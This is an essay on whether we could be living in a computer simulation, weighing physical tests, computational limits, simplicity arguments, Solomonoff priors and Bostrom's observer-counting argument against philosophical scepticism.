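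The point about equipment seems stronger, since a simulation could be coherent and still crash once a month. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that simulations that need little computing power should outnumber those that need a lot, and may have less well-controlled glitches. If so, a life without glitches is evidence against being in a typical simulation.

### Choosing the possibilities

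The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. In Huemer's example, someone travels 100 miles in between one and two hours, so their speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If every speed is equally likely, the probability is 2/3, because any speed above about 67 miles per hour makes the trip that short. Huemer thinks 2/3 is correct because the speed explains how long the trip takes, and he holds that we should spread probability evenly over the quantity that explains the other.

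This rule undermines Huemer's own example of the static. The operators' aims and abilities explain which experiences the brain gets, so we should apply indifference to operators, as Huemer himself says. He still counts pictures because he thinks both calculations lead to the same conclusion. But the astronomically small numbers come only from counting pictures, so a sceptic who applies his rule doesn't have to accept them.

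The rule also leaves open how to divide the operators. Huemer names eight possible aims, including realism, and weighting them equally would put the chance of a realistic aim at 1/8. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* divides simulated worlds into copies of a past civilisation, possible civilisations and impossible fantasy worlds. Equal weights would give copies of the past 1/3, and lifelike worlds of any kind 2/3. Neither list was drawn up for this purpose, and anyone could lower the 1/8 by splitting pleasure into several pleasures. Huemer puts the burden on the sceptic to name a natural division that makes our experience about as likely in a vat as in the real world. Caplan's remark suggests that this may not be very difficult.

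Huemer also answers philosophers who doubt that a low probability is enough to reject a claim. A ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, yet many people think you aren't justified in believing that it will. Huemer suggests that this is because you know some ticket will win, and your grounds for expecting yours to lose apply equally to the winning ticket. Sceptical scenarios are different because we don't know that any of them is true.

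Others doubt that anyone can know probabilities before experience. Huemer replies that nobody observes a probability directly. We have to infer it by judging how well the observations support it, and these judgements can't all rest on earlier ones. He adds that rejecting all such judgements wouldn't help the sceptic, who then couldn't claim that the real-world hypothesis is too improbable to believe.

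He needs to assume only that the broad vat hypothesis isn't vastly more probable than the real-world hypothesis to begin with, and he considers the two about equally simple and general. He doesn't claim to know the prior probability of the real-world hypothesis. Whether the real world is the simpler explanation is a separate question.

### God as a broad hypothesis

Huemer makes the same complaint about some explanations that appeal to God. He imagines a philosopher in 1787 who accepts Kepler's laws of planetary motion but suggests, against Newton, that God moves the planets along the paths Kepler described by will alone. God could just as well have moved them along other paths, or stopped following Kepler's laws on 2 January, so this theory makes the motions we observe very improbable.

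Berkeley can reply to the complaint by appealing to God's character. His God can cause any sensations whatever, but is also wise and good, and a good God who wants people to be able to plan their lives has a reason to make experience regular. We have no such information about the scientists with the vat. Huemer allows that theists can derive expectations from God's character, though he warns that the evil in the world may then count against the theory. Appealing to God's character also lowers the theory's prior probability, because the theory then requires a mind with that particular character and not just a powerful one.

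Huemer says that if someone found a mechanism that could produce only experiences like ours, he would take the resulting theory seriously. He would treat it as a new theory about what reality is like, comparable to Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves, rather than as a sceptical scenario.

### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

Anyone would notice a crash or a long delay, but physicists have proposed looking for subtler flaws. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) start from how physicists simulate the strong nuclear force, which binds atomic nuclei. These simulations replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and cover a region only a few millionths of a billionth of a metre across. Beane, Davoudi and Savage suppose that our universe is a far larger simulation of the same kind, run on a cubic grid using the method that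 needs the least computation, without the refinements physicists now use.

On such a grid, moving along the edge of a cube differs from moving along its diagonal. The difference would show only at enormous energies, and the most energetic particles we observe are cosmic rays, which reach the Earth from space. Protons above a certain energy should collide with the faint microwave radiation that fills the universe and lose energy, so few reach us. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology in the universe, puts this cutoff at around 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts. A grid would also impose a maximum energy. If the grid were coarse enough for that maximum to matter, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

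The observed number of cosmic rays falls off at roughly the expected energy. Beane and colleagues conclude that the spacing of any such grid is at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. They also used precise measurements of the magnetism of the electron and the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, but these gave weaker limits. If the spacing is much smaller than 10⁻²⁷ metres, the microwave radiation stops the protons before the grid can affect them, so cosmic rays can't be used to detect the grid.

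The test assumes that the simulator's software resembles our early simulation software. Beane and colleagues say that only the very earliest simulations are likely to lack the refinements, which would hide most of the traces. They expect our descendants to use grids that adapt to the scale of what they are simulating. So finding no pattern is very weak evidence that the world is real. Suppose one simulation in a hundred is crude enough to have shown a cubic pattern by now. Finding none then multiplies the odds that the world is real by 1 / 0.99, about 1.01.

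Finding a pattern would be more interesting but not conclusive. Some theories that involve no simulator also give space a preferred direction, and space might be a grid in a world that nobody is simulating. To judge what a cubic pattern showed, we would need to estimate how likely it was under each hypothesis.

### What a simulation would cost

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asks whether anyone whose universe obeys our physics could simulate our world. Black-hole physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit. Vazza combines these limits, assuming a computer as cold as the cosmic microwave background.

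| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it once (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁵⁹ |
| The Earth in lower resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The visible universe contains only about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ergs, so it couldn't power the first simulation. The second would take roughly as much energy as converting a whole cluster of stars into energy, and about as much again for every step of the calculation. The third needs only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes, but Vazza rejects it because it would run too slowly.

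Neutrinos are particles that can pass right through the Earth. Vazza argues that a simulation has to be fine enough to include the most energetic ones we have detected, which takes about 10³¹ steps for each simulated second. On the calculations he uses, the fastest possible computer is a black hole, and even that would need more than a million years to simulate one second.

But the people inside wouldn't notice, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down with everything else. Vazza says so slow a simulation is implausible for any purpose, but that is a judgement about what operators would bother to do, and Huemer's argument needs the same kind of judgement. The result also depends heavily on the length of the simulation's time steps. If they needed to be only as short as the shortest time anyone has measured directly, about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, the simulation would run more than 10¹¹ times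 faster, though still slower than real time.

A more serious difficulty is that Vazza's computer simulates the whole interior of the Earth in the detail that neutrinos require, whereas a less demanding program would calculate only what the detectors report. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* compares this to a video game that draws only the parts of a scene a player can see. Vazza notes in a footnote that the simulator could produce fake data to keep astrophysicists busy, using modest extra resources. It's not clear why neutrino readings would be harder to fake than pictures of galaxies.

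Vazza accepts that physics doesn't exclude a simulation of one person's brain activity in which everything else is a detailed hallucination. He thinks a world shared by many people would soon require a fine-grained model of the planet, because their experiments have to agree. But only the results that people record and compare have to agree. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* estimates that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ operations per second. At the higher figure, eight billion minds would take about 10³⁰. Vazza estimates that even the slower version of his black-hole computer could perform more than 10⁶⁷, which would leave ample capacity for simulating what those people perceive around them.

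All these limits apply only if the simulator's universe obeys our physics. Vazza also generated a million imaginary universes with different physical constants and found combinations that would allow the lower-resolution simulation, though he doesn't know whether any of those universes could support life. For universes with entirely different laws, he thinks nobody can test the hypothesis. He says that conscious creatures in the video game Pac-Man would measure energy in Power Pellets and never guess that gravity existed.

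Edge and Brown (2026) responded with a commentary in the same journal. Their summary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, agrees that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one, but denies that this affects the basic premise of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the hypothesis. They seem right that Vazza's strongest results concern complete copies. But anyone who avoids his limits by supposing that the simulators have different physics can no longer cite our own computers as evidence of what those simulators can do.

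### Whether a computer could produce our physics at all

Another test would be to look for something in nature that no computer could reproduce. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, explains why such a thing would be hard to find. He uses *physical Church–Turing thesis* to mean that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with as much memory as it needs, could calculate in advance the value of anything we can measure, given enough information about the present state of the universe. Physicists broadly accept the thesis, and Wolpert says nobody has ever proposed an experiment whose result a computer couldn't calculate even in theory. If the thesis is true, no experiment can rule out that everything we measure is the output of a program.

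Wolpert asks what would follow if the thesis held in our universe and if a universe could also contain a computer able to run any program. A computer in such a universe could simulate any universe that obeys the thesis, including its own. A computer that we built might therefore be simulating us. The simulation would lag behind the original, but the simulated people couldn't detect the delay.

Wolpert's theorem requires much less of the simulator's physics than Vazza's argument does. The simulator's universe must contain a general-purpose computer whose memory can grow without limit, and Wolpert sets aside whether our own laws allow one. Vazza's energy limits therefore don't count against the theorem, but the theorem gives no reason to think such a computer exists.

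Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that our universe can't be a simulation. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer could list them, they can't prove every arithmetical truth. They infer that no computable theory of physics can be complete, and that reality must include a non-algorithmic layer to settle the truths such a theory can't prove. A computer follows an algorithm, so on their view it can't reproduce that layer.

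The inference doesn't seem to work, because running a system is different from proving every truth about it. A laptop can run a program step by step, even though Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Similarly, a computer could produce each event in a universe without being able to answer every general question about that universe. To reach their conclusion, Faizal and colleagues also need physical events themselves to depend on the non-algorithmic layer. They cite undecidable problems in physics as support, but these usually concern infinitely many cases or a system of unlimited size.

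Even if physics contained something that no algorithm could produce, we couldn't establish this from observation alone. At any time, people have recorded only a finite number of results, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. The program might be extremely long, which would be a reason to give it a low prior, but its output would still match the evidence.

It may also be impossible to prove that we are in a simulation. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) conjectures that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could solve it. Even if the conjecture is true, we could still have strong evidence that we are in a simulation, such as a message from its operators.

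### Simulators that correct their mistakes

Beane and colleagues conclude that because a simulator with finite resources must use a grid with some spacing, the people inside might always, in principle, be able to discover it. But this assumes that the simulator does nothing to prevent them. It could add detail wherever someone points an instrument, or simply supply the reading that an unsimulated world would have given. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) adds that a simulation needn't match an unsimulated world perfectly to escape detection. A human mind might contain enough information to reveal whether it was simulated, but people couldn't use that information if the flaws were too small to find with their computing power.

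The operators of a simulation could also repair mistakes afterwards. Suppose a physicist sees a cubic pattern in her data. The operators return the program to a state from before the observation, fix the fault and run it again. The second time she sees nothing unusual, and nothing in her world records the first run. Alternatively, they let the program continue but remove the pattern from her memory, her notebook and her colleagues' hard drives. In that case her evidence didn't match the whole time, because for a few minutes she had good evidence of a simulation. But when she later asks whether she is in a simulation, she can use only her remaining memories and records, and these are what she would have in a real world where she had found nothing.

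If seeing a glitch would make the simulation hypothesis more probable, then not seeing one must make it at least slightly less probable. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the probability we have now is an average of the ones we might have after looking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, replying to news reports that a paper in quantum physics had disproved the hypothesis, titled his post *Because you asked: the Simulation Hypothesis has not been falsified; remains unfalsifiable*. That is true of a simulator who can correct everything, but the absence of glitches can still lower the hypothesis's probability.

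Perfect correction is also an added assumption, so it lowers the prior in the way Huemer describes. Suppose that a tenth of the prior for simulations belongs to those that never show a glitch, because they are flawless or repair every flaw. Each of the others has an even chance of showing a noticeable glitch in any ten years, and the real world never shows one. Ten years without a glitch then multiply the odds in favour of the real world by 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. After fifty years, the odds are about 7.8 times their starting value. They can never reach ten times that value, because nearly all the remaining probability of a simulation eventually belongs to those that never show a glitch.

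## Whether the real-world hypothesis is simpler

If a simulator corrects every mistake, observers inside the simulation will find no evidence of it. Many philosophers still prefer the real-world hypothesis because they think it explains our experience better. They rely on *inference to the best explanation*, which means believing whichever hypothesis would, if true, best explain the facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you find the remains of a snack on the kitchen table one morning and conclude that a housemate got hungry in the night. A burglar might have eaten the snack, or a housemate might have arranged the table to fool you, but these explanations seem more contrived.

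All three stories predict the same table, but you know from experience that burglars rarely stop to eat. Nobody has comparable experience of how often worlds turn out to be simulations. So when the evidence matches, a better explanation can make a difference only through the prior. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, assumes that a hypothesis is more probable if it explains the total evidence better. He is arguing against sceptics who accept such inferences but deny that they justify belief in an external world.

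### Russell's cat

Bertrand Russell gave a well-known version of the argument in *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He uses "sense-data" for the colours, sounds and so on that a person is directly aware of. Suppose a cat appears in one part of a room and later in another. If it exists when nobody is looking, it walked across. If it is only a set of sense-data, it stopped existing and then came into existence somewhere else. The cat also gets hungry between meals, and it would be odd for its appetite to grow while it didn't exist. Russell adds that a patch of colour can't be hungry at all. He finds it even harder to believe that there is no thought behind the words of someone speaking to us.

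Russell doesn't appeal to other people who see the same cat, because he knows about them only through his own sense-data. He also admits that it isn't logically absurd to suppose life is a dream, and that his argument is "less strong than we could wish".

Russell's argument is quite persuasive against the rival he had in mind, that nothing lies behind the sense-data. But a computer can keep a record of the cat's position while nobody is looking, update it step by step as the cat crosses the room, and increase a number for its hunger until it eats. Berkeley's God could keep track of the cat too. Russell gives us a reason to believe in something that lasts between observations and changes in a regular way, but it could be either a cat or part of a program.

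### Vogel on the extra rules a copy needs

In *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990), Jonathan Vogel considers a simulation that copies the causal structure of the real world, with computer files in place of objects and relations between files in place of causal relations between objects. Where real wind would chill your arm and move a sheet of paper, a wind file sends your brain a feeling of cold and activates a paper file, which makes you seem to see the paper move. If explanation depends only on which causes lead to which effects, the real-world and simulation hypotheses explain your experience equally well.

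Vogel replies that the copy needs additional laws. As Hasan presents the argument, two bodies can't be in the same place at the same time because of what it is to be a body in space, so we don't need a law of nature to explain why a vase can't stand exactly where a lamp is standing. In the computer, some other property replaces location, such as a number in a file, and two files can contain the same number unless the program has a rule against it. Video games have such rules, and when a programmer overlooks a case, a character may walk halfway into a wall. The simulation hypothesis has to add this kind of rule as a further fact. Vogel concludes that the real-world hypothesis is the better explanation because it leaves fewer regularities unexplained.

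Hasan doubts that this example works. Vases and lamps consist of particles, and perhaps only the forces between those particles stop a vase and a lamp from occupying the same place. Those forces could have been different, so the real-world hypothesis would need a law here too. Vogel was aware of this complication and later gave another example, the triangle inequality. Going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going straight there. If the kitchen is 3 metres from the hall and the hall is 4 metres from the study, then the study can't be 20 metres from the kitchen in a straight line. This follows from geometry, whatever the forces are. But a computer that stored a separate distance for each pair of rooms could store 3, 4 and 20, so it would need a rule against such combinations.

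A sensible programmer wouldn't store distances like that. She would give each room coordinates and calculate the distances using Pythagoras's theorem, so the triangle inequality would hold as a matter of arithmetic. Vogel could reply that the programmer might have chosen a different formula, whereas real distances have to obey the inequality. But her choice of formula is one general fact, and so is the fact that the real world contains things arranged in space. The two seem about equally simple.

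Hasan makes a similar objection using a demon. If an infallible demon produces our experiences by imagining a world in space, the triangle inequality holds in the imagined space too. Kevin McCain replied to a similar objection in 2014 that this requires the demon to choose to imagine such a space and then keep to its plan, and it didn't have to do either. Hasan answers that the real world didn't have to be arranged as it is or remain stable either.

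His own argument for the real world concerns how things look from different angles. A round coin looks elliptical from most positions, and from a few it looks like a circle or a line. One view doesn't determine the coin's shape, since an egg could produce the same ellipse, but further views rule out the egg. From a moving train, nearby bushes seem to rush past while a distant barn hardly moves. We can explain all these changes with a few stable shapes, a moving viewpoint and ordinary geometry.

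Hasan argues that the computer explanation would be less unified, because the program might need a separate rule for each position of the viewer to connect the coin file with an image file. It would need separate rules if the programmer had stored every image separately, but graphics software uses the same geometry to calculate all the views from a model of the three-dimensional scene. Hasan develops an idea of Laurence BonJour's into a different objection to explanations that rely on such a model.

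### BonJour on devices that imitate

BonJour (2003), discussed by Hasan, distinguishes *analog* from *digital* explanations of experience. In an analog explanation, the causes of an experience have roughly the features that the experience presents. For example, a coin looks round because it is round. In a digital explanation, something contains a representation of a round coin, and a mechanism uses it to produce the experience a real coin would have produced. The explanation counts as digital whether the representation is in a computer or in the imagination of a demon.

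BonJour thinks it is arbitrary to explain experience by something utterly unlike what we experience, because we could have no basis for preferring one such mechanism to another. Hasan finds this unsatisfactory, since a sceptic can say that a huge number of rivals, none preferable to the others, only makes the real-world hypothesis harder to defend.

BonJour also suggests that a digital explanation depends on an analog one. The digital explanation works only if a real coin would produce these experiences and the mechanism successfully imitates that coin, while the analog explanation needs only the first condition. Similarly, a loudspeaker can explain piano music heard through a wall only if a piano would sound like that and the loudspeaker reproduces the sound well.

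As BonJour recognises, this doesn't count against the hypothesis that God causes our experiences, because God couldn't fail to imitate a coin. A computer could fail, but we have assumed that it succeeds, since otherwise the evidence wouldn't match. That added assumption lowers the prior probability of the computer hypothesis, as in Huemer's argument about the narrow vat hypothesis. How much it lowers the prior depends on what else we know. In many blocks of flats, for example, piano music through the wall is more likely to come from a loudspeaker than a piano, even though the piano is the simpler explanation, because far more people own loudspeakers.

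Hasan argues that the demon needs an intention to deceive us in addition to a representation of the whole world. A sceptic could drop the intention and say that the demon's ideas simply cause our experiences. But then nothing explains why I experience this room rather than the far side of the Moon, which the demon also represents. The real-world hypothesis explains this, because light reaches my eyes from the room but not from the far side of the Moon.

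A program could include simulated light and eyes. It would then contain a counterpart for everything in the real-world explanation, and the simulation hypothesis would also need a computer to run the program. This seems a better argument than Vogel's because it doesn't depend on which laws are necessary.

Hasan also answers the objection that the simulation is simpler because it replaces countless objects with a single computer. The reply is that every real object or moving part that helps explain our experience needs a corresponding file or idea, so counting the computer as one thing doesn't make it simple.

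Berkeley can still claim to need fewer *kinds* of thing than Descartes, who believes in bodies as well as minds. Hasan accepts that fewer kinds make an explanation simpler, other things being equal, and an idea of a cat is the same kind of thing as an idea of a planet. But Berkeley doesn't have this advantage over someone who thinks that minds are physical. The simulation hypothesis doesn't share the advantage, since computers are physical objects.

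### Whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true

Even if the real-world hypothesis is simpler, that may not make it more likely to be true. Bas van Fraassen argued that we value simple explanations because of our own interests and pleasures, which are no guide to truth. The natural reply, that simple theories have done well in the past, relies on observations of the world, and a person in a matched simulation would seem to have observed the same successes.

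In *The Abductivist Reply to Skepticism*, Beebe (2009) considers attempts to answer sceptics using inference to the best explanation. He argues that most versions have obvious and fatal problems. He thinks a version can avoid them if we can know without relying on experience that good explanations are more likely to be true, but he acknowledges that this idea also faces serious challenges.

Beebe later argued in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?* (2017) that sceptics themselves rely on explanation. He uses Dretske's example of a visitor who sees what looks like a zebra at the zoo. The bare suggestion that the animal is a mule doesn't challenge her belief, but the suggestion that it is a mule disguised as a zebra does, because that would explain the stripes. A sceptical hypothesis doesn't have to contradict the belief it threatens. Beebe repeats G. E. Moore's story of a Duke of Devonshire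 who dreamt that he was speaking in the House of Lords and woke to find that he was. The duke's belief during the dream was true, but we would hardly say he knew it, because the dream explains why he believed it.

On Beebe's account, sceptics can't dismiss the quality of an explanation as a matter of taste. But they can accept that a rival must be a reasonable explanation to be worth considering without accepting that the better of two explanations is more likely to be true. In the same way, a minimum voting age doesn't give older people more votes. A sceptic might also use our standards of explanation only to show that those standards fail to support our beliefs.

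It is also unclear how much simplicity should count. In *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, Bradley (2024) finds that plausible assumptions about good explanations favour the real-world hypothesis over some sceptical hypotheses, but only slightly.

### What the hypothesis has to explain

Littlejohn (2014), in *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism*, asks which facts the real-world hypothesis is supposed to explain and how we know them. The usual candidates are that our experiences are regular within each sense, that the senses agree, and that things usually appear where and how we expect. These are all patterns across experiences over time, so we have to remember earlier experiences to know about them. But scientists might have made a brain in a vat a moment ago and given it false memories of a long life.

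The philosophers Littlejohn criticises hold that a single experience of a hand can't justify believing in the hand, because a brain in a vat could have the same experience. By that standard, an apparent memory of yesterday's experiences can't justify a belief about them either. We can't use inference to the best explanation to show that our memories are accurate, because we would need those memories to know the patterns we are trying to explain. If memory can justify beliefs despite the possibility of deception, Littlejohn sees no principled reason to deny that sight can too, as Pryor's dogmatism allows.

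One reply is to start only from what I seem to see and remember now. My apparent memories fit together in great detail, and a long series of orderly experiences would explain why. Someone could have forged a forty-year diary last night, but they would have had to invent forty years of consistent details. If the reply works, it supports the claim that I had those experiences, and the argument that real objects caused them can build on that claim. But checking a lifetime of memories against one another takes time, and I have to rely on my memory while I do it.

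Littlejohn also notes that believing I have hands doesn't seem to involve an inference. Reynolds argues in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses* that sceptics mislead us into treating perceptual beliefs as inferences to the best explanation, when perception justifies them in another way. A defender of the inference can admit that nobody comes to believe they have hands by inference. Russell admits this, since he thinks we find the belief already in ourselves when we begin to reflect. The inference might still give someone who has begun to doubt the belief a reason to keep it.

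### Measuring simplicity in bits

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, developed a theory of prediction in the 1960s that puts a number on simplicity. It starts by writing an observer's data as a string of zeros and ones and asks which computer programs would produce that string. Suppose we choose a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular program of *n* bits is 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves its weight. We then add the weights of all the programs whose output begins with the data *x*:

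M(x) = sum of 2⁻ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ⁽ᵖ⁾ over every program p whose output begins with x.

The theory doesn't count a program that only adds bits to one already counted, so the total can't exceed 1. The probability that *y* follows *x* is M(xy) / M(x), apart from a correction for programs that stop producing output.

*Law without law* (Müller, 2017) illustrates the idea with a string of a million zeros and the results of a thousand coin tosses. The zeros make a string a thousand times longer, but a short program can print it. The coin tosses have no pattern, so the simplest way to describe them is usually to list them all. The million zeros therefore get a much higher probability.

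Now suppose that one program calculates our world directly and outputs what an observer in it would experience. A second program first calculates a host world and then a computer in that world, which simulates ours. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the ratio of their weights is

2⁻ⁿ / 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁰⁾ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

A difference of twenty bits in program length makes the real-world hypothesis about a million times as probable as the simulation hypothesis at the start, and matched evidence leaves that ratio unchanged. Twenty bits is less than it usually takes to store three letters of text. A program that needed a thousand extra bits to specify the host would be about 10³⁰¹ times less probable, a far larger factor than the small advantage Bradley found.

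These numbers depend on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can express a program written in another by adding a translator, so the lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of the translator. But the translator can easily be longer than 20 bits, and someone could invent a language with a very short command for "a computer in a host world runs the following". In that language, the simulation might be the shorter program. Müller says that nobody can identify a correct language, even in principle.

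For ordinary predictions, the choice of programming language matters less as data accumulate, because the data rule out programs that predict badly. But no data can rule out just one of two programs with the same output, so the effect of the language on the odds between them never shrinks.

A host program might also be shorter than a direct description of our world. Suppose that describing our world directly takes 1,000 bits, while the host program takes 300 and runs about a million simulated worlds, including ours. Picking out one world in a million takes about 20 more bits, so describing our world as a simulation takes about 320. The simulation then has about 2⁶⁸⁰ times the weight of the direct description.

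If the host instead runs every possible program, picking out ours takes about 1,000 bits, for a total of 1,300, and the direct description has 2³⁰⁰ times the weight. The result depends on whether the host tends to produce worlds like ours, which is much the same question Caplan asked Huemer. A shorter description doesn't require a simulator either, because a natural law that produced a million universes with different physical constants could also take fewer bits to describe than just one of them.

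Prediction also doesn't require us to choose between programs that give the same output. Suppose three programs fit the data so far. A 10-bit program describes the real world, a 12-bit program describes its simulated match, and an unrelated program has 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1. The first two predict that the next bit will be 1, and the third predicts 0, so the probability of a 1 is 10/11, or about 91%. If we swapped the weights of the real-world and simulation programs, the probability would still be 10/11.

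If some program can calculate the chances of each new observation, Solomonoff's predictions come close to those chances in the long run. But this guarantee covers only the predictions. To conclude that our world is probably not a simulation, we must also assume that a program's weight is the probability that the world works as the program describes. That assumption is another form of the claim that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, so someone who agrees with van Fraassen has no reason to accept it.

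### Starting from the observer

Müller, a physicist, takes these predictive probabilities as fundamental and doesn't assume an external world. He starts with an "observer state", a string of bits that contains all of an observer's memories and present observations, including information the observer isn't conscious of. His central assumption is that a version of Solomonoff's probability determines what the observer will experience next. He means this as a real chance that doesn't depend on what the observer believes. For example, an insect crawling off the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it can't anticipate one.

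Müller then proves that patterns tend to last. The result covers any property of an observer state that a computer can check and that can always continue to hold, such as being at least 90% ones. As the property keeps holding, the chance that it will hold at the next step approaches 1. It does so quickly enough that the chances of failure at each step, given that the property has held until then, add up to a finite number.

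This result alone doesn't tell an observer which pattern to expect. Suppose every bit so far has been a 1. This fits both "always 1" and "1 until the billionth bit, then 0". Müller compares this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about predicates that change their meaning at a certain date. A program for the second pattern also has to specify when the change happens, so it will usually be longer and have less weight.

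From these assumptions, Müller derives a much stronger result, that observers will probably seem to live in an external world governed by simple probabilistic laws. Russell thought the simplicity of a lasting world was a reason to believe in it, whereas Müller starts with a preference for simplicity and derives the appearance of such a world from it. His view somewhat resembles Berkeley's, except that a mathematical rule, rather than God, keeps experience orderly. On this view, the real-world and simulation hypotheses differ little, because both would describe the same observer states and neither would describe what fundamentally determines them.

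The choice of programming language is a problem here too, so Müller counts a result as a prediction of his theory only if it holds for every choice. A million-to-one preference for the real world would not qualify. His theory also assumes that observers never forget anything, so it can't properly describe simulators who erase people's memories of a glitch. He regards this assumption as a defect.

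Müller can't directly test what his theory implies about unusual cases, such as simulating a person on a computer. He hopes that correct predictions in ordinary physics would give us more reason to trust the theory in those cases. But he also argues that its predictions must agree with those of our best physical theories wherever we can gather data. A physicist who believes in a real external world would then make the same correct predictions, so their success would not change the odds between that physicist's view and Müller's.

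## Counting simulated observers

Evidence that fits a real world and a simulated one equally well leaves the prior odds between them unchanged. Simplicity is one way to set those odds. In his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Nick Bostrom in effect proposed another, which is to estimate what share of observers with experiences like ours live in simulations. If nothing in a person's experience shows whether she lives in a simulation, then perhaps her confidence that she does should equal that share.

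While Descartes relied only on the possibility of a demon, Bostrom argues that if what scientists believe about computers is right, the world may well contain a great many simulated people.

### Three alternatives and a formula

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, whatever its material. He also assumes that a "posthuman" civilisation, one whose abilities far exceed ours, could run huge numbers of *ancestor simulations*, which recreate its own history with conscious people in them. He concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

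1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive long enough to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations.

The reasoning is a count. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains as many people as the history it copies, the fraction of observers who live in simulations is

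f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1).

The product is the average number of simulated histories for each original one, and the 1 represents the original. Suppose 1% of civilisations run 1,000 simulations each. A hundred civilisations then have 100 original histories and 1,000 simulated ones, so about 91% of observers live in simulations. If only one civilisation in 100,000 runs that many simulations, the figure drops to about 1%. Bostrom expects N_I to be so large that f_sim is close to 1 unless one of the two fractions is almost zero.

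David Chalmers is broadly sympathetic to the argument but finds several faults in the formula. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his 2022 book, he points out that people in the distant past didn't have experiences much like ours, and that many simulations would cover less than a whole history. He thinks these errors change the figures by perhaps a couple of orders of magnitude. A large enough N_I can offset that, but in the 1% example, dividing the ten simulated histories per original by 100 lowers the fraction from 91% to 9%.

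More seriously, the formula leaves out unsimulated observers who come later. A posthuman civilisation might settle biological people on other planets to act out human history, or build robots with human-type experiences. Chalmers says that concluding simulated people would outnumber these unsimulated observers requires a further assumption, perhaps about the resources needed to create each kind.

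### From a fraction to a credence

A *credence* is a degree of belief. To get from the fraction to a credence, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x,

where SIM is the claim that I live in a simulation. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that 60% of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. Someone who knows nothing else about her own DNA should be 60% confident that she carries it.

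Suppose a woman is 70% confident in either the first or the second alternative. She should then be at least 30% confident in the third, so her credence that she lives in a simulation should be about 30% or more. Bostrom himself doesn't conclude that we are probably simulated. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites him as giving a probability of around 20%, and Godfrey-Smith (2023) puts Chalmers's at about 25%.

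Chalmers also corrects the logic. Bostrom's argument shows that we should be confident that *either* we are sims, as Chalmers calls simulated people, *or* something prevents sims from being the majority. It doesn't show that either one of the first two alternatives is true or we should be confident that we live in a simulation. Someone might have strong but misleading evidence that nobody ever runs ancestor simulations, and she would then be reasonable to think she isn't in one, even if the first two alternatives are false. Chalmers calls anything that would prevent sims from being the majority a "sim blocker" and adds several to Bostrom's two. For example, conscious sims may be impossible, they may take too much computing power, or simulators may avoid making them for ethical reasons.

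### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The DNA comparison concerns an ordinary fact about a person. A *self-locating belief* is about which of several observers or situations in the world is one's own, and it is less obvious how to assign credences to such beliefs. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defends an answer with a story about Dr. Evil, a villain who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him and put the duplicate in a replica of the base, where he has exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

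Elga thinks Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original, and so ought to surrender. If Dr Evil reasoned that he is safe on the moon and that a duplicate's troubles don't concern him, the duplicate would reason the same way and be wrong.

Elga's principle is that an agent should give equal credence to situations that it can't tell apart from the inside, provided they belong to the *same possible world*, meaning the same complete account of how things are. A stronger principle without this condition would require you to be as confident that you are a brain in a vat, in a world quite unlike the one you believe in, as you are that you are reading this normally. Elga calls the stronger principle absurd.

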